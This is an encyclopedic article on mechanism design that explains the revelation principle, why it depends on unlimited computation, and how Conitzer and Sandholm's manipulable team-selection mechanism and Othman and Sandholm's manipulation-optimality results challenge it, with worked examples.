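# Mechanisms that rely on participants' limited computation, and critiques of the revelation principle

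## The revelation principle and what it assumes about computation

Mechanism design is the study, in economics and computer science, of how to write rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. For example, an auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and an election official does not know whom the voters really prefer. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an outcome, such as who gets a painting and at what price. The party that runs the mechanism is called the centre. Participants choose their messages to get the outcome they want, so the designer has to predict what they will send.

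Under the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others established in the 1970s, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of a mechanism in which participants simply report their preferences and have no reason to lie. A designer looking for the best auction can therefore search only among the truthful ones. The proof takes a few lines and assumes that computation is no burden for the participants or the centre.

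### Types, auctions and equilibrium

A participant's type, written $\theta_i$ for participant $i$, is their private information, usually their preferences. In an auction of one item, the type can be a single number, the most the bidder would pay. Participant $i$ with type $\theta_i$ gets utility $u_i(\theta_i, o)$ from outcome $o$, and social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities.

In a direct mechanism, each participant's only message is a report of their type. *CSC304 Lecture 11*, by Shah, notes that the report need not be honest. It also gives a deliberately silly example of a mechanism that is not direct, in which participants have a value between 0 and 1 for an item but can only dive left or dive right. It makes little sense to ask whether a dive is truthful, but one can still ask who gets the item.

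The first-price sealed-bid auction is a direct mechanism. Each bidder submits a number, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Someone who bids their full value gains nothing even by winning, so bidders bid less than their value. In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Vincent Conitzer's dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* shows why honesty is best here by considering a bidder who already knows every other bid. This bidder can either win at a price equal to the highest rival bid or lose, and wants to win exactly when the item is worth more to them than that price. Bidding one's true value achieves this, so an honest bidder does as well as one who knows all the other bids.

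A strategy $s_i$ is a plan that assigns a message to every type the participant might have. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each participant's strategy is best whatever messages the others send. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, it is best on average, given that the others follow their equilibrium strategies and that types come from a probability distribution (the prior) that everybody knows. A direct mechanism is truthful if reporting one's real type is an equilibrium strategy, and strategy-proof if doing so is best whatever the others do, as in the second-price auction.

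### The proof by simulation

Any mechanism with an equilibrium can be turned into a second mechanism in which participants report their types to the centre. Let $g$ be the original mechanism's outcome rule, which turns messages into outcomes, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the equilibrium strategies. The centre works out the message $s_i(\theta_i)$ that each participant would have sent in the original mechanism, applies $g$ to those messages, and announces the result. Conitzer describes this as wrapping the old mechanism in an interface layer and compares it to the proxy agents on eBay, which bid on a user's behalf.

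If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. A participant who reports a false type $\hat\theta_i$ merely causes the centre to send $s_i(\hat\theta_i)$ in their name. They could have sent that message in the old mechanism too, and since the old strategies were an equilibrium, it would not have helped:

$$u_i\big(\theta_i,\, g(s_i(\theta_i), s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta_i,\, g(s_i(\hat\theta_i), s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big)$$

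Here $s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ stands for the other participants' messages. For dominant strategies the inequality holds whatever the others' types are, and for Bayes-Nash equilibrium it holds after averaging both sides over those types, which completes the proof.

The standard example is a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose your rival bids half their value. A bid of $b$ (no higher than ½) then wins whenever the rival's value is below $2b$, which happens with probability $2b$, so your expected gain is $2b(v-b)$, where $v$ is your own value. This is largest at $b = v/2$. Bidding half your value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

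In the direct version, the centre halves each report and enters the result as a bid. If the bidders report 0.8 and 0.6, the centre enters bids of 0.4 and 0.3, and the bidder who reported 0.8 wins and pays 0.4. This bidder would not gain by shading the report as well, because the centre has already shaded the bid by the right amount. A report of $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ if it wins, for an expected gain of $r(0.8 - r/2)$. Reporting the true value of 0.8 yields 0.32, while reporting either 0.6 or 1 yields 0.30.

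Honest reporting is best only on average over the other bidder's possible values. If the winner had known the other report was 0.6, a report of 0.61 would have won at a price of 0.305. The direct version is therefore truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense but not strategy-proof. A second-price auction with the same two honest bidders would have charged 0.6, although both auctions have an expected revenue of one third.

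### Where computation enters the proof

The proof assumes that participants in the old mechanism have already found their equilibrium strategies and are playing them. With two uniform bidders, finding them takes one line of calculus. In general, a strategy has to specify a message for every possible type, so with 100 possible bids and 100 possible values there are $100^{100}$ strategies. Conitzer concedes that a clever algorithm might find the best one without checking them all, but he reports that in some settings it is NP-hard (a term explained below) to find even the best reply to strategies one already knows. A real participant usually has to work out what the others will do first.

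If participants fall short of their best strategies, the old mechanism produces a different outcome, which may be better or worse, and the truthful mechanism in the proof reproduces an outcome that never happened. If the centre instead simulates the imperfect strategies people really use, the inequality above no longer holds. An imperfect strategy sometimes picks the wrong message, so a false report might lead the centre to send a better one. The new mechanism is therefore direct but no longer truthful.

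The simulation also replaces people's original messages with full reports of their types, and it assumes that working out and sending these reports takes no effort. A bidder's report for one painting is a single number, but for twenty items that the bidder might value in any combination, it is a list of 1,048,575 numbers, one for each possible bundle. Shah's left-or-right mechanism needs one bit from each participant, while its direct version needs an exact value. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass show in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that honest reporting can stop being an equilibrium when sending the whole type takes a lot of effort.

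The centre must also compute everyone's equilibrium strategy as well as the outcome, which requires knowing the prior. In a first-price auction, for example, bidding half one's value is the equilibrium strategy for two bidders with uniformly distributed values, but not in most other cases. The centre therefore takes on any computation that was hard for the participants. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives the best-known counterexample, in which the best truthful mechanism is too hard for the centre to run but a manipulable one is easy to run.

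The revelation principle is still a valid theorem, and its conclusion holds for participants and centres with unlimited computation. When a premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that some truthful mechanism is at least as good as every alternative, though one may still be in a particular case. Anyone who proposes a manipulable mechanism therefore has to show what advantage it has over truthful ones.

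The revelation principle combines two claims. The first is that the designer loses nothing by using a direct mechanism, in which participants report only their types. The second is that, among direct mechanisms, the designer loses nothing by requiring a truthful one, in which honesty is a best strategy. Burdensome reporting undermines the first claim. Conitzer and Sandholm's mechanism is direct but not truthful, because participants sometimes gain from a false report, and it is a counterexample to the second claim.

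### Which equilibrium the participants play

The revelation principle also makes an assumption unrelated to computing power, that participants will play the equilibrium the designer picks. A mechanism can have several equilibria, and the proof reproduces whichever one is picked. Conitzer gives the example of a first-price auction in which two bidders can bid only 1 or 2, each values the item at 2 or 2.5 with equal probability, and a coin flip settles ties. In one equilibrium both always bid 1, and in another both always bid 2, so the coin decides who gets the item in either case. In a third, each bids 1 with the low value and 2 with the high one, and the item goes to whoever values it more. A designer who cares about social welfare would prefer this third equilibrium. But the direct mechanism built from it is the same game with the bids relabelled as reports, so both bidders always claiming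 the low value is still an equilibrium, alongside honesty.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers designers who score a mechanism by its whole set of equilibrium payoffs. The score is never below the worst payoff or above the best, and it varies continuously with the set. He proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the score always equals the best payoff, and he calls the revelation principle a principle of optimism.

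His simplest construction has two participants, each with type 0 or 1, and a direct mechanism whose outcome is the pair of reports. Both participants get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets a high payoff $b$ when both are honest and a lower payoff $a$ in every other equilibrium. A second mechanism gives each participant one extra message, C, with payoffs that make C always better than lying and, once nobody lies, make honesty better than C. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, so the designer is certain to get $b$. No direct mechanism can do this, because it has exactly as many messages as types. A designer who gives any weight to the bad equilibrium therefore strictly prefers the mechanism with the extra message.

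Whitmeyer also finds an exception. Suppose the designer can set payments freely, participants' utilities are additive in money, each participant cares only about their own type, and the types are independent. Then, for any equilibrium payoff, some direct mechanism comes arbitrarily close to it and has honesty as its only equilibrium. Many auction models meet these conditions, so the designer's optimism matters most where payments are impossible. Uncertainty about the prior is a more serious problem. If at least two participants each have at least two possible types, and the designer does not know the prior exactly, the principle fails in some environment however optimistic the designer is. The principle holds again if participants report the prior along with their types, but only if the designer is optimistic.

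### NP-hard problems

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. You can check a proposed list quickly, since there are only 44,850 pairs to look up. Finding such a list is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a method that does significantly better than trying them all.

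NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the search for friends and tens of thousands of others. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most results about mechanisms that are hard to manipulate assume that it does not.

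The exponential time hypothesis, a related assumption, held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that beats this bound. The algorithm does not affect NP-hardness, because its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, and Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. It also has no practical use yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

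For mechanisms, the more serious limitation is that NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Unless P equals NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs. Whether typical inputs are hard is a separate question, called average-case hardness. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. A voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate might be easy to manipulate in nearly every real election.

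### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

In voting there are usually no payments, and there the case for relying on hardness is strongest, because truthful rules are so scarce. A manipulation is a false report that gives the participant a better outcome than the true one would. A voter who abandons a hopeless favourite to help a second choice beat a third is manipulating. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule is open to this. Suppose there are at least two voters and at least three candidates, voters may rank the candidates in any order, and the rule involves no chance. Then the rule cannot have all of these properties at once:

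- every candidate wins under some set of votes;
- no single voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins;
- the rule is strategy-proof.

Randomness helps little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a randomized strategy-proof rule must be a lottery over rules in which either only one voter has any influence or only two candidates can win. Restricting preferences helps more. If the candidates sit on a line and every voter prefers candidates closer to their own favourite point, choosing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof. Payments can also make a mechanism strategy-proof, as in the second-price auction.

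The revelation principle extends Gibbard and Satterthwaite's impossibility result from direct voting rules to all others. If a procedure with several rounds or unusual ballots gave every voter a dominant strategy, the simulation argument would turn it into a strategy-proof direct rule with the same results, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved impossible. Redesigning the procedure therefore doesn't help when voters can compute anything. But the theorem shows only that some voter, in some situation, can get a better result by casting a false ballot. It doesn't address how hard that ballot is to find, and a designer can try to exploit this difficulty when voters have limited computation.

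## A manipulable mechanism that does better than every truthful one

In Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexample, a participant who wants to gain by lying has to solve an NP-hard problem to find the right lie. If the participant finds it, social welfare is the same as under the best truthful mechanism. If the participant misses it, social welfare is higher. (The same paper also makes a separate case for mechanisms with several steps.)

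### Choosing a team

Conitzer and Sandholm describe the example in terms of graphs. Othman and Sandholm retell it in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* as a story about a manager, which is easier to follow.

A company has to choose a team of $k$ people from $n$ employees, some of whom are friends. In the graph, each employee is a vertex and an edge joins each pair of friends. A team in which no two people are friends is an independent set, called a friendless team here. Finding one of a given size is NP-hard, because it is the same problem as finding a group of mutual friends, such as 300 on Facebook, with friends and strangers swapped.

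Everyone knows who is friends with whom, and two people care which team the company chooses. The manager gets a utility of 1 if the team is friendless. The manager may also have one favourite team, and gets another 3 if the company chooses it. The human resources director gets 2 if the team includes at least one pair of friends, and 0 otherwise. These are all the possible cases:

| Manager's type | Team chosen | Manager | Director | Social welfare |
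|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a friendless favourite | The favourite | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Has a favourite that includes friends | The favourite | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Has a favourite | Another team, friendless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a favourite | Another team, with friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Has no favourite | A friendless team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no favourite | A team with friends | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only the manager has private information. There is one type $\theta_X$ for each possible favourite team $X$ and a type $\theta_0$ for a manager with no favourite, giving $\binom{n}{k}+1$ equally likely types. The designer wants to maximize expected social welfare but cannot use payments or randomization. The director sends no message, so the manager doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour. Dominant-strategy and Bayes-Nash equilibrium therefore coincide, and the theorem holds for both.

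### Why the best truthful mechanism has to find a friendless team

A designer who already knew the manager's type would grant every favourite, and would assign a team with friends to a manager who has no favourite. The table shows that no other choice does better for any type. But if a friendless team exists, this ideal rule isn't truthful, because a manager with no favourite gets 0 by admitting it and could get 1 by naming a friendless team as their favourite.

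One way to remove the temptation is to grant every favourite and to give a manager with no favourite a friendless team whenever one exists. Every manager then gets their best possible outcome, so none has a reason to lie. Compared with the ideal rule, welfare falls from 2 to 1 for one type of manager, an expected loss of $1/(\binom{n}{k}+1)$.

The alternative is to refuse some favourites. If the centre refuses a manager's favourite, the manager gets another team and welfare is at most 2 instead of 4 or 5. Refusing even one favourite therefore lowers expected welfare by at least $2/(\binom{n}{k}+1)$, which is more than the first approach loses in total. So every optimal truthful mechanism grants all favourites. Such a mechanism must give a manager with no favourite a friendless team if one exists, since that manager could otherwise get one by lying.

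The optimal truthful mechanism is hard to run because, when the manager reports having no favourite, the centre must find a friendless team of size $k$ or show that none exists. An algorithm that did this quickly for every graph would solve the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

### Leaving the search to the manager

Conitzer and Sandholm's manipulable mechanism is simply the ideal rule. It grants every favourite and gives a manager without one a team with friends. The centre can run it easily, because it only has to put two friends on the team and fill the remaining places with anyone. (This assumes that the company has at least one pair of friends and that $k$ is at least 2.)

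Managers with a favourite get it by being honest and have nothing to gain from lying. A manager without one can gain only by naming a friendless team, and has to find it first. This is the same NP-hard problem that the centre faced in the truthful mechanism. There are three possible results:

- If no friendless team exists, no lie helps. The team includes friends, as it would under the truthful mechanism.
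- If the manager finds a friendless team and names it, welfare is 1, again the same as under the truthful mechanism.
- If a friendless team exists but the manager misses it, welfare is 2, where the truthful mechanism would have produced 1.

Othman and Sandholm point out that people who can't find their best lie may submit their best guess at it, or something arbitrary, rather than the truth. In this example that does no harm, because a wrong guess names a team with friends and welfare is still 2. Mistakes by managers who do have a favourite would do harm, but these managers only have to be honest, and Othman and Sandholm suggest that the centre could publish a list of the types for which honesty is best. They call a mechanism with these properties manipulation-optimal.

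### Four people around a table

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan sit around a table in that order and each is friends with their two neighbours, so the graph is a cycle with four vertices. For $k = 2$ there are six possible teams. Four are pairs of neighbours, who are friends, and the other two, Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan, are friendless. With the no-favourite type, this makes seven types, each with probability 1/7.

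Under the best truthful mechanism, welfare is 5 for each of the four favourites with friends, 4 for each of the two friendless favourites, and 1 for the manager with no favourite:

$$\frac{4\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 4 + 1}{7} = \frac{29}{7} \approx 4.14$$

Under the manipulable mechanism, only the last term can change. If the manager with no favourite finds neither friendless team, that term becomes 2 and expected welfare is $30/7 \approx 4.29$. If the manager finds one of them, expected welfare is again $29/7$.

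A third mechanism never chooses a friendless team. It is truthful, because a manager with no favourite cannot get a friendless team by lying, and a manager with a friendless favourite gets 0 whatever they report. But welfare falls from 4 to 2 when the manager's favourite is one of the two friendless teams, so expected welfare is only $(4\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 2 + 2)/7 = 26/7 \approx 3.71$.

### What the designer gains, and who pays

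The manipulable mechanism moves the hard problem from the centre to the manager. A centre that can't solve that problem can't run the best truthful mechanism. If it insists on truthfulness and its search finds no friendless team, it has to refuse all friendless favourites in case one exists, which is the worse mechanism that scored 26/7 at the table of four. So when the manager fails to find the lie, the manipulable mechanism beats the best truthful one by a little, and can beat the truthful one that a limited centre can run by more.

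If the manager solves the problem, welfare is the same as under the best truthful mechanism, and if not, it is higher, so the designer doesn't have to assume the manager will fail. Making a voting rule hard to manipulate usually provides no such guarantee, because the result may be bad if a voter does find the manipulation. Conitzer and Sandholm add that an honest manager never ends up with negative utility, so someone who doesn't want to search can safely take part.

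The manager would rather have the truthful mechanism, which does the search for them. When the manager misses a friendless team, the director gets 2 instead of 0 and the manager gets 0 instead of 1, so total welfare rises but the person who couldn't do the computation is worse off. The welfare figures also leave out the effort of searching. If that effort lowers the manager's utility, a successful search leaves the two of them worse off in total than under the truthful mechanism (assuming the centre could have searched without any loss of welfare), and a failed one reduces the gain.

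### Payments and lotteries

Conitzer and Sandholm leave open whether their theorem still holds if the designer can use payments or randomization. Short calculations answer both questions for this construction.

Payments remove the manipulable mechanism's advantage. Suppose the manager has to pay the director 2 whenever the company chooses a friendless team. A manager with a friendless favourite still wants that team, since $4 - 2 = 2$ is better than nothing. A manager without a favourite would get $1 - 2 = -1$ by naming a friendless team, so prefers to be honest. The centre can now use the ideal rule, which is truthful with this payment. Expected welfare at the table of four is 30/7 whatever the manager can compute, and the centre only has to check whether the team the manager names includes friends.

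The price of 2 is the loss that a friendless team causes the director. The second-price auction also charges people for the losses they impose on others, since the winner pays what the item was worth to the runner-up. If utilities are additive in money and the designer can set payments freely, such charges can in general make a mechanism that chooses the welfare-maximizing outcome truthful. A manipulable mechanism then can't produce more welfare than the best truthful one, though it might still be easier to run.

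Allowing lotteries doesn't change the optimal truthful mechanism. Suppose a manager with no favourite gets a friendless team with probability $r$. To keep this manager honest, the centre can't give a friendless team with probability above $r$ to anyone who names one as their favourite. Raising $r$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers welfare by $\delta$ for the no-favourite type, but allows a gain of $2\delta$ for each type with a friendless favourite. Since all types are equally likely, $r = 1$ is best whenever there is a friendless team. The centre therefore still has to find one.

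### How large the gain can be

Othman and Sandholm call the setting artificial, and the small size of the gain supports that description. The manager's failure adds 1 to welfare, but only for one of the $\binom{n}{k}+1$ types. There are 10,272,278,170 ways to choose a team of 10 from 50 employees, so the expected gain is about one ten-billionth, compared with a total welfare of 4 or 5.

The problem also isn't hard at that size. A computer can check all ten billion teams, and there are much faster methods. The web page *Find a maximum independent set faster than O(1.1996^n)* gives the best published bound as of August 2026, which Mingyu Xiao and Hiroshi Nagamochi proved in 2017. For $n = 50$, $1.1996^n$ is about 9,000, ignoring constant factors. A larger company makes the search harder, but it also makes the gain smaller. With 300 employees and a team of 30, the gain is about one in $10^{41}$.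 In general, when all types are equally likely, the gain is roughly one divided by the number of teams that an exhaustive search would have to check. For the gain to be even one in a million, the problem must be small enough for a laptop to solve almost immediately.

The obvious remedy is to make the no-favourite type more likely. Let its probability be $q$, and let $P$ be the combined probability of all the types whose favourite is friendless. Compared with the ideal rule, there are two truthful mechanisms to consider:

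- Granting every favourite, and giving a manager without one a friendless team, loses 1 with probability $q$, so the expected loss is $q$.
- Refusing all friendless teams loses 2 with probability $P$, so the expected loss is $2P$.

Refusing only some of the friendless teams is worse than refusing none, because a manager with no favourite can still ask for one of the others. So the mechanism that grants every favourite is optimal only if

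$$q \le 2P.$$

If the designer makes $q$ any larger, the best truthful mechanism is the one that refuses friendless teams. It is easy to run, since the centre only has to check whether the team the manager names contains a pair of friends. The manipulable mechanism also loses its guarantee. It beats the best truthful mechanism by only $2P$ when the manager misses the lie, and does worse by $q - 2P$ when the manager finds it.

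Now suppose that all favourites are equally likely, as in the original example, and that a fraction $f$ of all possible teams is friendless. Then $P = (1-q)f$, and the condition becomes

$$f \ge \frac{q}{2(1-q)}.$$

For the no-favourite type to have a probability of 10 per cent, at least one team in 18 must be friendless, and for 1 per cent, at least one in 198. So a manager who picks teams at random and checks each for friends will find a friendless one in at most 18 or 198 attempts on average, respectively.

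This also bounds the gain for every possible pattern of friendships. A manager who tries $m$ random teams fails to find a friendless one with probability $(1-f)^m$. Since $q$ is less than $2f$, the expected gain is less than $2f(1-f)^m$. This bound is largest when $f = 1/(m+1)$, where it is about 0.0007 for a thousand attempts. So if favourites are spread evenly over all teams, a manager can eliminate nearly all of the benefit just by guessing a thousand teams at random.

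### Hard graphs and typical graphs

NP-hardness adds a further uncertainty, because it concerns only the worst graphs, and a given company's pattern of friendships may be an easy one.

Researchers have had to revise their estimates of the difficulty even for the worst graphs. The exponential time hypothesis implied that no algorithm could find the largest independent set in $2^{o(n)}$ time, where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of vertices $n$, but that hypothesis has been refuted. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives a slightly weaker bound from the satisfiability hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that is still open. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm solves the problem in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The worst graphs would then still be very hard, but this would not show that typical graphs are hard.

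A variation on the example addresses both the small gain and the worst-case hardness by dropping the assumption that all favourites are equally likely. Suppose a secret group $S$ of $k$ employees is chosen at random. No two members of $S$ are friends, and a separate coin toss determines whether each other pair of employees are friends. With probability ½ the manager's favourite team is $S$, and otherwise the manager has no favourite. Everyone can see the friendships and knows how they arose, but only a manager whose favourite is $S$ knows which group it is.

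If $k$ is large enough, $S$ is almost certainly the only friendless team of its size. Then $q$ and $P$ are both about ½, which easily satisfies $q \le 2P$. Expected welfare is 2.5 under the best truthful mechanism. Under the manipulable one, it is 3 if a manager without a favourite never finds $S$. Refusing friendless teams would yield only 2.

Finding $S$ is the planted clique problem with friends and strangers swapped. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) gives the range of sizes for which researchers believe no fast algorithm can even detect a hidden group. The range runs from about $2\log_2 n$, below which the group doesn't stand out from those that arise by chance, to about $\sqrt{n}$, above which known methods detect it. For 1,000 employees that is roughly 20 to 32 people. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) gives one version of the conjecture,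 which is that for some group sizes in this range, no fast algorithm's probability of answering "yes" differs by more than one third between graphs with and without a hidden group. A manager who could find $S$ could also detect it, so under this conjecture a manager without a favourite finds $S$ at most about a third of the time. On typical graphs, the expected gain is then at least about one third.

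So the gain in the original example is tiny only because its types are evenly spread. But the variation is even more contrived, because it requires a manager's favourite team to be the answer to a search problem that neither the centre nor a manager without a favourite can solve. It is hard to think of a workplace where that would be true.

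## How far that advantage extends

In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the manipulable mechanism does as well as the best truthful one if the manager finds the lie and better if the manager doesn't. In 2008 Othman and Sandholm asked where else a designer can get this guarantee. Their main result is that the guarantee is impossible if even one participant has two possible types that call for different lies, and most manipulable mechanisms have many such types.

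### Two conditions

Othman and Sandholm let the designer care about more than social welfare. The designer's objective for an outcome $o$ is

$$M(o) = \sum_i \gamma_i u_i(o) + m(o),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the weight on participant $i$'s utility and $m(o)$ is whatever the designer wants for other reasons. Weights of 1 with $m = 0$ give social welfare. Affine welfare allows any positive weights and any $m$ that is never negative. For an auctioneer who cares only about revenue, the weights are 0 and $m$ is the total payment.

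A type is manipulable if someone of that type can gain by reporting another. When everyone plays optimally in a manipulable mechanism, the revelation principle supplies a truthful mechanism with the same outcomes, its truthful equivalent. The manipulable mechanism is manipulation-optimal if it meets two conditions:

- **Benchmark condition:** no other truthful mechanism does at least as well as the truthful equivalent for every combination of types and better for some combination.
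- **Windfall condition:** whenever someone fails to play their best manipulation and this changes the outcome, the designer's objective is strictly higher than under optimal play.

The windfall condition covers every kind of mistake, but only mistakes by people whose types give them a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm assume that everyone else is honest. They suggest that programmers could build this honesty into software that takes part on people's behalf.

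### Why two different lies are too many

Suppose participant $i$ could have type $a$ or type $b$, both manipulable, and the other participants' strategies are fixed and optimal. The best lie for type $a$ leads to outcome $A$, and the best lie for type $b$ leads to a different outcome $B$. Let $R(o)$ be everything in the designer's objective at outcome $o$ except $i$'s own utility.

Someone of type $a$ might tell $b$'s lie by mistake, which produces $B$ instead of $A$. The windfall condition requires this to help the designer:

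$$\gamma_i u_a(A) + R(A) < \gamma_i u_a(B) + R(B).$$

Someone of type $b$ might make the opposite mistake, which has to help as well:

$$\gamma_i u_b(B) + R(B) < \gamma_i u_b(A) + R(A).$$

When we add the two inequalities, the $R$ terms cancel:

$$\gamma_i\big[u_a(A) + u_b(B)\big] < \gamma_i\big[u_a(B) + u_b(A)\big].$$

But type $a$ does best by telling $a$'s lie, so $u_a(A) \ge u_a(B)$, and likewise $u_b(B) \ge u_b(A)$. Since $\gamma_i$ is never negative, the left side can't be smaller than the right, and the windfall condition fails.

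The team example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there is a second kind of manager, who has no favourite and gets 1 if everyone on the team is friends with everyone else. The mechanism gives both kinds a team with some friends and some strangers, so both have a reason to name a different team. If the manager who wants a friendless team names an all-friends team by mistake, welfare rises from 1 to 2, because the director is happy. If the manager who wants an all-friends team names a friendless one, welfare falls from 3 to 0. Together the two mistakes lower welfare by 2, which is what the two managers lose. The algebra above shows that, across two swapped lies like these, the designer's objective always falls by the participant's own losses multiplied by the participant's weight.

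A first-price auction is much further from meeting the condition. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, each bidder's best bid is half their value, so every positive value requires a different bid. A bidder who mistakenly bids too low and still wins costs the auctioneer money.

### When each participant has only one reason to lie

If nobody has more than one manipulable type, the answer depends on who takes part and what the designer wants:

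| Who reports a type | Designer's objective | Can a mechanism be manipulation-optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | Social welfare | No |
| One participant | Affine welfare | Yes |
| Several participants | Social welfare | Yes, if the centre can't use lotteries |
| Several interchangeable participants | Social welfare | No, if the mechanism is anonymous and has dominant strategies |
| Several interchangeable participants | Affine welfare | Yes |

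With one participant, social welfare is that person's utility, and a mistake can't raise it. In the team example, welfare also included the director's utility, so it could rise when the manager missed the lie. The director sends no message, so Othman and Sandholm count the director's utility as part of $m$, which makes the example one of affine welfare.

They also reduce that example to three types and two outcomes. The manager wants a team with friends, wants one without, or has no preference, and the company chooses one of the two kinds of team. The payoffs are as before, so the best lie for a manager with no preference is to ask for a team without friends. This lie takes no computation, and it becomes hard only if the manager has to name the actual team. A mechanism can therefore be manipulation-optimal even when its manipulation is trivial to find.

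For several participants, Othman and Sandholm construct a game between two people, here called Rosa and Carl. Each has type L or type H and reports one of the two. The payoffs depend on the person's real type:

| Rosa reports | Carl reports | Outcome | Rosa gets if L / if H | Carl gets if L / if H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | $o_1$ | 1 / 3 | 1 / 4 |
| H | L | $o_2$ | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| L | H | $o_3$ | 0 / 0 | 3 / 6 |
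| L | L | $o_4$ | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Whatever the other does, each of them does better by reporting H, so the truthful equivalent always chooses $o_1$. Adding up the payoffs gives social welfare for each pair of real types:

| Real types (Rosa, Carl) | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $o_3$ | $o_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| L, H | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| H, L | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| H, H | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

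If both are L, any mistake raises welfare from 2 to at least 3. If only Rosa is L and she admits it, welfare rises from 5 to 6, and if only Carl is L and he admits it, from 4 to 5. The windfall condition therefore holds. In each of these cases except one, someone who makes a mistake ends up with 0 instead of 1, and the other person gains more than that. (The exception is when both are L and both admit it, which leaves Rosa with 3 and Carl with 0.)

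For the benchmark condition, consider a truthful mechanism that does at least as well as always choosing $o_1$. It must choose $o_1$ for two H types, since no other outcome yields 7. If only Rosa is L, the one improvement is $o_3$, but she would get 0 from it and could get 1 by claiming to be H. Carl has the same reason to lie if he is the only L and the centre chooses $o_2$. So the mechanism must choose $o_1$ in these cases too. With two L types, every other outcome gives one of them 0, and that person could get 1 by lying, so the mechanism must again choose $o_1$.

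This argument works only if the centre can't use chance. Suppose the centre tosses a coin between $o_2$ and $o_3$ when both report L, and otherwise chooses $o_1$. If both are L types, honesty gives Rosa an expected 2 and Carl 1.5, while either would get 1 by lying. If the other person reports L, an H-type Rosa gets 3 from honesty and an expected 2.5 from lying, and an H-type Carl gets 4 from honesty and an expected 3 from lying. If the other person reports H, the outcome is $o_1$ whether or not one lies. The mechanism is therefore truthful, and its expected welfare for two L types is 3.5, more than the 3 that the manipulable mechanism produces when both fail to find the lie.

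Rosa and Carl have different payoffs. Othman and Sandholm consider it more common for participants to be interchangeable and for the mechanism to be anonymous, meaning that it ignores who made which report. When the objective is social welfare, these conditions rule out manipulation-optimal mechanisms with dominant strategies. If everyone is L, the windfall condition implies that they are all better off when all admit it than when all claim to be H. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the centre can resolve with a truthful mechanism. If H types also prefer the all-L outcome, the centre always chooses it. Otherwise, the centre chooses the all-L outcome when everyone reports L and the all-H outcome when anyone doesn't. Nobody then gains by lying, because an L type could only prevent the outcome they prefer and an H type could only bring about one they don't. Since this mechanism beats the truthful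 equivalent, the benchmark condition fails. The proof is complete for two types. For more types, Othman and Sandholm assert without proof that nobody acquires a new reason to lie.

Affine welfare again allows an exception. In Othman and Sandholm's example, two L types each get 2 if both claim to be H, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The designer's payoff $m$ in these cases is 0, 3 and 5 respectively. The objective is therefore 4 under optimal play and 5 after any mistake, although the participants' combined utility falls from 4 to 2 or 0. (The published payoffs for H types seem to contain a misprint. As printed, an L type's mistake lowers the objective from 6 to 5 when the other person is H. Swapping two entries changes the 5 to 7, and the result then holds.) Lotteries don't undermine this example, because $o_1$ is the best outcome for an L type, who can always get it by claiming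 to be H.

### Whether strict improvement is too much to ask

The impossibility proof for two manipulable types relies on every mistake making the designer strictly better off. If mistakes only had to do no harm, the two inequalities could both hold, but only as equalities. Othman and Sandholm conclude that every best lie would then have to be worth the same to the designer. If the participant's utility has any weight in the objective, types $a$ and $b$ must each be indifferent between $A$ and $B$ as well.

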